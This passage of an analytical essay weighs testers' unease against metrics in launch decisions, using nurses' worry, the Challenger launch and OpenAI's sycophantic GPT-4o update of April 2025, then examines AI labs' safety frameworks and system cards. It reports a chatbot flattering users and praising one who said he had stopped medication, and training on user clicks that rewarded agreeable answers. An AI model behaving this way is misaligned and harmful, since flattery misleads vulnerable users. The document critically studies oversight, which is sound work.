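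The scores predicted transfers to intensive care better than most published formulas that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients from their vital signs. The formulas were tested on other patients in other hospitals, so this may not contradict the usual finding that formulas predict better than experts. The nurses could also see the vital signs, so they had all the information a formula had and more. And a nurse's worry can help cause the transfer it predicts, because a worried nurse calls for help and the people who come may move the patient to intensive care.

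When their worry rose to 4, nurses called a doctor or another senior clinician 98 percent of the time. In 43 percent of cases, someone came to the bedside to examine the patient. Some of the other calls may have needed only advice or a new prescription. But the clinicians on the phone hadn't been told about the scoring system and had no way of knowing how good a signal the nurse's worry was.

Many hospitals already let nurses act on worry alone. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that worry is often an official criterion for calling for help when other signs look normal. Nurses in those hospitals don't have to prove that a patient is in danger, the way Boisjoly had to prove that the O-rings were unsafe. A false alarm takes some of a clinical team's time, which is a much smaller loss than postponing a shuttle launch.

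### When intuition is trustworthy

Kahneman, one of the authors of *Noise*, and Gary Klein, another psychologist, spent years on opposite sides of this question. Kahneman had studied people's mistakes, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions without being able to say how. When Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to map their disagreements in 2009, they found that they mostly agreed. They think that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

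1. The situation contains reliable clues about what will happen, whether or not the expert can name them.
2. The expert has had enough practice to learn those clues, with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. In one study, nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how they knew. Interviewers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified the clues. Some of these hadn't appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other hospitals now teach the clues to new nurses. An expert who can't explain a worry may therefore be able to do so if someone asks the right questions.

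Stock pickers and people who forecast politics decades ahead fail the first condition, because there are few reliable clues for them to learn. Bad feedback can be as harmful as none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and, by not washing between patients, spread the infection that made the hunches come true.

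An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a worry is justified, because wrong intuitions feel just like right ones. Skill also doesn't carry over well from one task to another. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid bills may be bad at detecting fraud.

By these standards, Boisjoly was in a weak position to predict a disaster. He had examined the O-rings from one very cold launch, and no booster joint had ever failed completely. But he claimed only that the launch would be unlike any that had gone well. Klein regards recognizing an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. Similarly, Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research indicating that a doctor's gut feeling depends more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the disease. People can learn what is normal from ordinary days, which are plentiful, without ever seeing a disaster.

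This is encouraging for product testers, who may have used dozens of sound versions and very few dangerous ones. But a new version is supposed to be different, and a tester who is good at noticing changes may still be bad at telling whether they are harmful.

Kahneman and Klein also recommend the "premortem", an exercise that lets people voice a worry without having to prove it. Before a team commits to a plan, everyone imagines that the plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first, which makes it easier for junior people to criticize the plan.

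### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a product. The metrics look good, but a tester feels uneasy about it. OpenAI was in roughly this position before its GPT-4o update of April 2025. The figures below are invented. About 2 percent of the company's new versions have a serious fault. Testers feel uneasy about 50 percent of faulty versions and 5 percent of sound ones. Metrics look good for 80 percent of faulty versions and 95 percent of sound ones.

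Out of 10,000 versions, 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound. Testers feel uneasy about 100 of the faulty ones and 490 of the sound ones, so the chance of a fault is 2 percent for all versions but 100 in 590, or about 17 percent, for those that make testers uneasy. Of the 590 versions that make testers uneasy, 80 faulty ones and about 466 sound ones also have good metrics, so the chance of a fault in this group is 80 in 546, or about 15 percent.

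Likelihood ratios give the same result more quickly. The ratio for unease is 50/5, or 10, and the ratio for good metrics is 80/95, or 0.84. Multiplying them by the original odds of a fault gives

2/98 × 10 × 0.84 = 0.17,

and odds of 0.17 to 1 are a probability of about 15 percent. The good metrics barely reduce the risk because most faulty versions have them too.

Suppose a delay would let the company find and fix the fault. The company pays for the delay every time, but avoids the harm only when there is a fault, which is about 15 percent of the time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about seven times as much as the delay. If the delay would uncover only half of such faults, that threshold doubles.

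The false-alarm rate makes a large difference. Throughout the table, testers notice half of the faulty versions, and only the share of sound versions that worry them changes.

| Sound versions that cause unease | Chance of a fault, given unease | Chance of a fault, given unease and good metrics | Delay pays if the harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 15% | 7 times the delay |
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 13 times |
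| 30% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 36 times |
| 50% | 2% | 1.7% | 59 times |

If testers worry about 30 percent of sound versions, they catch as many faults as before, but their worry is only weak evidence of a fault, and a sensible manager might well launch. If they worry about 50 percent of sound versions, their worry is no evidence at all. Engineers face the same problem when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* sets out a framework for choosing the threshold and uses the space shuttle as one of its examples.

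Even when testers' unease is good evidence, it should decide a launch only if the harm from a fault falls within a certain range. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, that range is between seven and about 112 times as bad as a delay. Above it, the company should wait even if no tester is worried, because a version that has good metrics and worries nobody still has a 0.9 percent chance of a fault. Below it, the company should launch even if the testers are uneasy. With a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, the range shrinks to between 36 and 82 times.

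The calculation assumes that among faulty versions, and separately among sound ones, those that worry testers are as likely as the others to have good metrics. This could easily be wrong, because the same visible symptoms might both worry testers and worsen the metrics. But only 40 of the 200 faulty versions have bad metrics, so at least 60 of the 100 that worry testers must have good ones. If only 60 do, and nothing changes for the sound versions, a version that worries testers despite good metrics has about an 11 percent chance of being faulty. If testers notice only faults that don't show up in the metrics, the chance is about 18 percent.

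When several testers are uneasy, it matters more whether they formed their views independently. If two reached the same view separately, the chance of a fault would rise to 63 percent, even with good metrics. If the second is worried only because the first is, the chance stays at 15 percent. A company can learn more by asking its testers to write down their concerns before they talk to each other.

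Most companies don't know their testers' false-alarm rate, but it is fairly easy to estimate because it depends only on sound versions, and nearly all versions are sound. After 20 sound releases, testers with a 5 percent rate will have worried about one on average, and testers with a 30 percent rate about six. It takes far longer to learn what share of faults they notice, since only one version in 50 is faulty. The company has to write down each worry when it is raised, including the ones it ignores.

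NASA had a short record of this kind in January 1986. Vaughan reports that engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the night before it. If they had had a 30 percent chance of doing so before each safe launch, the chance of no such warning in the 24 earlier missions would have been about 1 in 5,000. The record showed, without any data on O-rings, that the engineers weren't in the habit of asking for delays. It couldn't show how readily they would raise a false alarm in extreme cold, because they had hardly ever faced it.

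## Good metrics against testers' unease: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them instead of what was true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes a review in which the metrics looked good but some testers felt uneasy, and explains why the company went ahead with the launch. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, expected OpenAI's account to become a standard reference on how AI companies make such decisions. The account is also a company's explanation of its own mistake, and employees later gave reporters a somewhat different version.

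### How OpenAI reviewed its updates

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small changes to the model's training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below answers.

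Each new version then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks in math, coding, chat and personality | OpenAI doesn't say so |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff who spent time talking to it | OpenAI doesn't say so |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, but also its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
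| Small A/B tests | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers, and how they used the model | OpenAI doesn't say so |

Even some of the safety evaluations had little power to stop a launch. Those for made-up facts and deception mostly tracked OpenAI's progress.

The people who did the vibe checks designed the models' behavior and knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should act, which prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI says it had always valued hands-on testing for serious safety risks, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. But its process for personality was looser, and it did not yet treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch.

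### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

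By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but together had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI thought the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, while the new signal from users' clicks probably favored agreeable answers. Lambert adds that when training rewards a model for several things, the model tends to improve at whichever is easiest. Google's tests of separate design details could also miss the effects of combining changes.

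### What OpenAI knew before the launch

According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. Researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. Some expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during testing.

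The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and it now calls this "the wrong call". So it had considered the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the metrics.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become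 an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures, but it doesn't say that daily return counted in HH's favor.

The accounts differ most on what the testers said. A member of the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The Times reported that the team found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged the problem.

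Both could still be true. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say exactly when the team created the channel, and it may have been about GPT-4o in general, which would fit OpenAI's admission that staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI may also have meant only that no tester used the word in a formal report on this version. But if the team described the behavior as specifically as the Times suggests, its warning was concrete but not quantified, like Roger Boisjoly's warning about cold O-rings.

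The order of events is also uncertain. The Times places the vibe check after the A/B tests, while OpenAI lists it before them, though the list may not be chronological. If the vibe check came last, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B tests.

OpenAI says the rollback restored a version with "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. But the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

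### What the lawsuits add

People who say ChatGPT harmed them have since sued OpenAI, and some of their claims describe events similar to the April decision. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week before the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The suit also blames GPT-4o's design for Lines's suicide attempt, which followed conversations on March 28, 2025, four weeks before the update. If the suit is right about the cause, the model was already dangerous for some people by then.

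The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) goes further and calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations. OpenAI describes it as unintended. To argue that it was deliberate, the complaint relies on press reports and published studies, such as a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. These sources provide evidence of how the chatbot behaved, but little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

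Lambert had already heard the theory of deliberate flattery from respected people in AI and rejected it. People training models' behavior at several companies had told him they were not remotely thinking about keeping users coming back. The Times reported that OpenAI's product team watched the return rate closely, but both accounts can be true. If engineers make several versions for other reasons and the company picks the one users like best, it will tend to pick the most flattering one, even if nobody wanted that.

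Internal records may eventually settle some of this. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on June 12, 2026, on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena seeks records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and details about sycophancy. Eight states sued the company in October, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

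### Whether the launch was unreasonable at the time

In hindsight, it is easy to say that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. Willison (2025) came close to saying this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's and published the same day. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss seemed to be trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. But we should also ask what a careful manager could have concluded on April 23, without knowing how the update would turn out.

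Lambert gives the best defense of the launch. Models often feel odd, and it can be very hard to tell why. Testers can also talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. His example is Claude 3.7, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Many programmers considered it worse than its predecessor because it behaved strangely, although the problems were minor. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all the signals it had for this one looked good. In his view, researchers are trained to improve measurable scores, so letting a feeling outweigh those scores goes against their instincts.

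The testers' complaint also had an innocent explanation. The update was supposed to change the model's personality, so people who knew the old version well would probably have noticed a different tone even if nothing was wrong.

How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on its likelihood ratio, but neither OpenAI's account nor the Times investigation reports how often they had been uneasy about earlier versions or how those versions turned out. Georgetown Law lists as open questions what internal reports of sycophancy exist, including any from expert testers, and what OpenAI did about them. Answers would help, but they would cover only sycophancy and leave out false alarms about other faults.

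In any case, if testers had raised no concerns about the earlier major updates, that would be only modest evidence that they rarely raise false alarms. Suppose four of the five major updates came before April 2025 and all four were sound. Testers who feel uneasy about 30 percent of sound versions would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no concern about any of them. OpenAI could get a longer record from the many candidate versions it never released, but only if it found out which of them had faults.

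The launch looks defensible on the testers' record alone. The stronger case against it is that the good metrics were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The new version was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the A/B test evaluated it partly by the same clicks, so a version that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well. The test probably measured what users liked accurately, but a flattering model was at least as likely to pass it as a sound one, so passing it was no reason to think the testers were wrong.

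Having hundreds of signals didn't help much. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so a hundred good scores provided little more evidence about it than one would have.

A larger A/B test would have had the same problem. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Their clicks would barely affect the average, and they may well click thumbs-up when the chatbot endorses a delusion.

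OpenAI could have known most of this beforehand. It had discussed the risk and written a rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec. Georgetown Law cites research from 2023 in which models trained to predict human preferences often favored convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones. The Times reports that Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on its own. Trying an existing test would have taken little effort, though it might have missed this kind of gushing praise.

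Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. This is doubtful as a general rule, since Microsoft's staff did no better than chance when they guessed which version of a page had won an A/B test. But they were guessing what users would click on, which the test measured directly. OpenAI's testers were judging whether the model behaved as the Model Spec said it should, which users' clicks didn't measure.

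OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update because of the testers' flags, but it could also have delayed it for a few days and asked the testers to show what bothered them, much as a nurse's worry can prompt a bedside check in many hospitals. Staff could have given the new version bad business plans and messages from imaginary users in distress, then compared its answers with the old version's. Users found the problem within a weekend, so a search prompted by the testers' complaints would probably have found it too. Meanwhile, everyone would have kept using the existing model. OpenAI hasn't said what problems such a delay would have caused.

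OpenAI could withdraw the update, whereas NASA couldn't call back a shuttle, and the rollback took only a few days. That made launching a less risky way to find out whether the testers were right, but it could still harm users. By OpenAI's estimate, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a rollback does nothing for someone who has already quit a medication on its advice. The company also couldn't be sure of noticing a problem. The Times reports that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It caught HH because the flattery was blatant enough for users to mock in public. GG was less blatant and stayed in use for about a month before HH replaced it.

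The damage from the April decision is harder to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. But HH was in use for only about four days, so many of these people probably never used it.

The decision therefore looks like a mistake even without hindsight, though a smaller one than ignoring a clear warning. Although OpenAI had some reason to doubt its testers, it had little reason to think that the A/B results resolved their concerns.

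### What OpenAI promised to change

The May 2 account lists several reforms:

- **Blocking launches.** OpenAI would formally approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop. It committed to blocking launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.
- **Hands-on testing.** Spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
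- **Better measurement.** OpenAI would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- **Volunteers.** Some versions would go first to users who had chosen to try them and give direct feedback.
- **Announcements.** The company would tell users about even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy evaluations are the easiest of these to carry out, and they turn the concern that OpenAI missed into another metric. This will help future testers who suspect flattery, because they can point to a score instead of having to win an argument. But the score covers only a known fault. Testers may next be uneasy about something else, and having more metrics could make them easier to overrule. Lambert warns that having so many measurements can lull people into thinking the measurements are complete.

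The new metric could also become less reliable with use. If engineers adjust a model until it passes the evaluation, they may remove the obvious flattery that the evaluation detects and leave subtler kinds. Georgetown Law reports that experts were already warning of more skillful, less noticeable sycophancy.

The promise to block launches on qualitative signals addresses the testers' problem more directly, but it leaves open how many testers must be uneasy, how strongly, and who decides. If one uneasy tester could block a launch and most new versions made at least one uneasy, OpenAI would hardly launch anything. If managers could dismiss unease they found unconvincing, they could repeat their April decision. To set a sensible threshold, the company would need a record of its testers' past concerns, but keeping one isn't on its list of reforms.

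## What each explanation predicts for AI companies

OpenAI's April 2025 launch fits more than one of the four explanations. A single decision isn't enough to tell them apart, but they predict different things over many launches. The table gives one prediction for each and a finding that would count against it. A "launch paper" is whatever the people deciding on a launch read beforehand.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
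|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers stop noticing what they can't measure | Launch papers leave out testers' unease | Launch papers describe the unease, and the company launches anyway |
| Numbers protect officials from distrust | Numerical criteria spread as regulators, courts and the press push harder | Outside pressure grows, but the criteria stay in words |
| Judgment is lost on its way up a hierarchy | Unease counts for less with each layer between tester and decider | Equally good warnings count equally at any distance |
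| Numbers usually deserve to win | Most recorded flags prove to be false alarms | Flags often reveal faults that the metrics missed |

Serious faults are rare, so most flags will be false alarms even if the testers are good, as with the Mayo Clinic nurses' highest worry scores. A high share of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that companies are right to favor metrics over testers' judgment. If they are right, testers should flag sound versions at about the same rate as faulty ones, or their flags should add no information beyond the metrics.

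### Whether safety frameworks became more numerical

The best public evidence on the distrust explanation comes from safety frameworks, in which AI companies list the dangerous abilities they watch for and explain what they will do if a model has one. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised theirs, and outside pressure has grown. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

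The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin between the models it had tested and larger ones that might be dangerous, according to the company's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). After a year, the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The two lessons it drew were that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company should track its own compliance better, after finishing one round of tests three days late.

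Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, relies even more on judgment. It says the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Earlier versions tied thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were fixed grades of protection. The new version recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control, and it concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. For example, a model crosses the threshold for novel biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, and no test score corresponds to that.

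OpenAI's revisions are harder to classify. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous ability. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists five criteria a risk must meet, including that it be measurable, which is close to Yankelovich's second step. But the framework also names areas for further research, so OpenAI wasn't assuming that other risks don't exist. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not stating how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, which leaves a lot to judgment.

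Google DeepMind has added both levels and judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end in an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which make its scale finer but not numerical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels prompt an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical.

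So the frameworks did not become steadily more numerical as the pressure grew, and Anthropic's became less numerical. This counts against the prediction, but less than it otherwise would, because companies can't adopt numerical criteria that nobody knows how to construct. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

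The British actuaries in Porter's history are a better comparison for AI companies than the Army Corps of Engineers. California's law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leaves most of the content to the developers, much as Britain's 1870 insurance act left valuation methods to actuaries. The Corps lost much of its discretion once it faced opponents with rival figures, and in 2026 Anthropic also faced an outsider with figures.

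### The threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's policy has one important numerical threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets it if AI progress is at least twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and at least twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so models advance by a factor of 3 × 3, or 9. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18.

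In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

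METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes the result: progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, with about 80 percent of the current acceleration tentatively attributed to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

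Others were less cautious. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The choice of benchmarks could move the number to either side of two, much as the choice of interest rate could decide whether a dam was judged worth building, so the number didn't settle the matter. But it gave critics a specific claim to dispute, which is the part of Porter's theory that fits best. METR could object that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and nobody could have objected so precisely to "a strong argument".

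However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers have to trust METR's judgment of it. Crossing the threshold would have required an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but it would not by itself have stopped a launch. The policy's strictest protections are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone.

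### How system cards rule out dangerous abilities

A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In early cards, companies could rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model failed a test of an easier one. Once models pass nearly every test in a benchmark, the benchmark is "saturated" and companies can no longer cite a failure as proof of safety, though passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

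Anthropic reached this point with its tests of AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and the conclusion rested mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that better tools and supporting software could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

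Expert judgment has replaced benchmarks here, and it has some merit. People who use a model every day get quick feedback on what it can't do, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. They get much less practice at forecasting what three months of better tools will achieve. The sample was also small. If one in six employees had disagreed, a random group of 16 would still have been unanimous about 5 percent of the time. And an employee of a company about to release a model has some reason to find it safe, so a reassuring answer should count for less.

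People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. The tools have improved enormously since, and one rough check suggests that staff at Anthropic aren't wildly wrong now. They informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra works out what speedup METR's findings imply:

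1. If overall progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes more, perhaps ten times.

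Ten is close to 12, but Cotra says substantially more or less is plausible, so the check could hardly have ruled out 6 or 20.

Anthropic's judgments about biology became less certain over the same year. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 could help make known biological and chemical weapons but had not crossed the company's second threshold, for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty, and raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the biology threshold either.

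*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence for the November decision. Expert teams used the model on one of two demanding exercises, and graders scored their reports.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Time graders thought the same work would take without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
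| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without it | 27 of 32 |

The card also described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant research and overrating the novelty of a minor variation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," he wrote, though he thought this usually led to good decisions. He wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that this method would let Anthropic notice a model's sudden leap in advance. He objected much more strongly to the company's decision on AI research, probably because that threshold came with a number he could hold the company to.

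Most of the biology figures are opinions, so a grader's 3 out of 10 has the same weakness as a loan officer's 6 out of 7 for honesty. The figures also conflicted. The estimated time savings rose by almost 80 percent while feasibility stayed low, so somebody had to decide which mattered more. Setting a cutoff beforehand would make it harder to favor the convenient figure, but the people choosing it would have had no clearly dangerous earlier models to learn from.

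### Judgment that permits a launch

A tendency to trust only numbers doesn't explain these decisions. When benchmarks could no longer settle the question, Anthropic asked its staff and outside experts, and trusted their answers. But the answers it most visibly trusted allowed it to go ahead, whereas the answer from OpenAI's testers in April 2025 would have held back a launch.

The challenge to Boisjoly on the eve of the Challenger launch fits a double standard in which companies accept judgment that favors a launch but demand numbers to back judgment that opposes one. The two AI cases don't establish that double standard, because they also differ in the metrics available. OpenAI had attractive metrics that conflicted with its experts' judgment, while Anthropic's benchmarks could no longer settle the question. A fair comparison would need a company whose experts were reassured by a model despite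 alarming test results. If the company launched that model on the experts' word, the double standard would be hard to deny.

AI companies have sometimes treated judgment as a reason for caution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra, based on internal tests "in addition to expert assessments". Anthropic likewise decided in late 2025 not to rely solely on its subjective assessments of AI research, and committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model. Neither company was overruling good metrics, though, and at OpenAI the experts and the tests supported the same conclusion.

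### What followed OpenAI's promises

OpenAI acted on the promise that was easiest to keep, which was to turn known concerns into metrics. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). That October, the company said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and some mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

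Outside rules may have widened the list of dangers too. The 2025 framework, which OpenAI published nine days before the sycophantic update, covered no danger that resembled flattery. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four risks with tiers, including "harmful manipulation", the same four that the European code singles out. Sycophancy isn't the same as manipulation, but a model that leads people into delusions could raise either concern. The distrust explanation fits this case fairly well, since outside pressure seems to have changed what the company formally assesses, even if it didn't supply a numerical cutoff.

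The promise to block launches on qualitative signals is much harder to check. The Astra announcement shows that OpenAI's experts can influence a decision about a severe risk, but that decision concerned hacking ability and was supported by test results. Testing the promise would require a case where OpenAI held back a model with good metrics because testers disliked its behavior. Customers would see at most a later release date, and the company would have little reason to explain the delay.

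### Whether unease reaches the people who decide

The first explanation predicts that unease will be missing from launch papers. The strong form of this prediction is wrong for OpenAI, which weighed the concerns that testers flagged before deciding against them. Published system cards also contain plenty of unquantified criticism, such as the remarks about Mythos 5.2's poor judgment. Decision-makers still see such remarks but may give them too little weight, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

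The explanation works better for an earlier stage, when a company chooses what to assess. Anthropic's policy lists automated research in AI, energy, robotics and weapons as a concern. It says that for now the company will test only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". The company is open about this choice and has other good reasons for it, since faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers. But testers can't easily raise concerns about a danger that nobody has been asked to examine.

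Anthropic's written procedure for its periodic risk reports looks designed to keep objections from getting lost between layers of the organization. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, receive the report and that feedback and make the decision. They then pass both to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so a critic's own words could reach the top in two steps. At least 200 employees get the final report without redactions.

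However, the procedure covers reports that appear every three to six months, not each launch. Anthropic also keeps written records when staff report possible breaches of the policy, and updates the board every quarter on these staff reports, whether or not they prove justified. This system is very close to what would be needed to record a tester's unease, but it wouldn't cover a model that merely feels wrong, because that isn't a breach of the policy.

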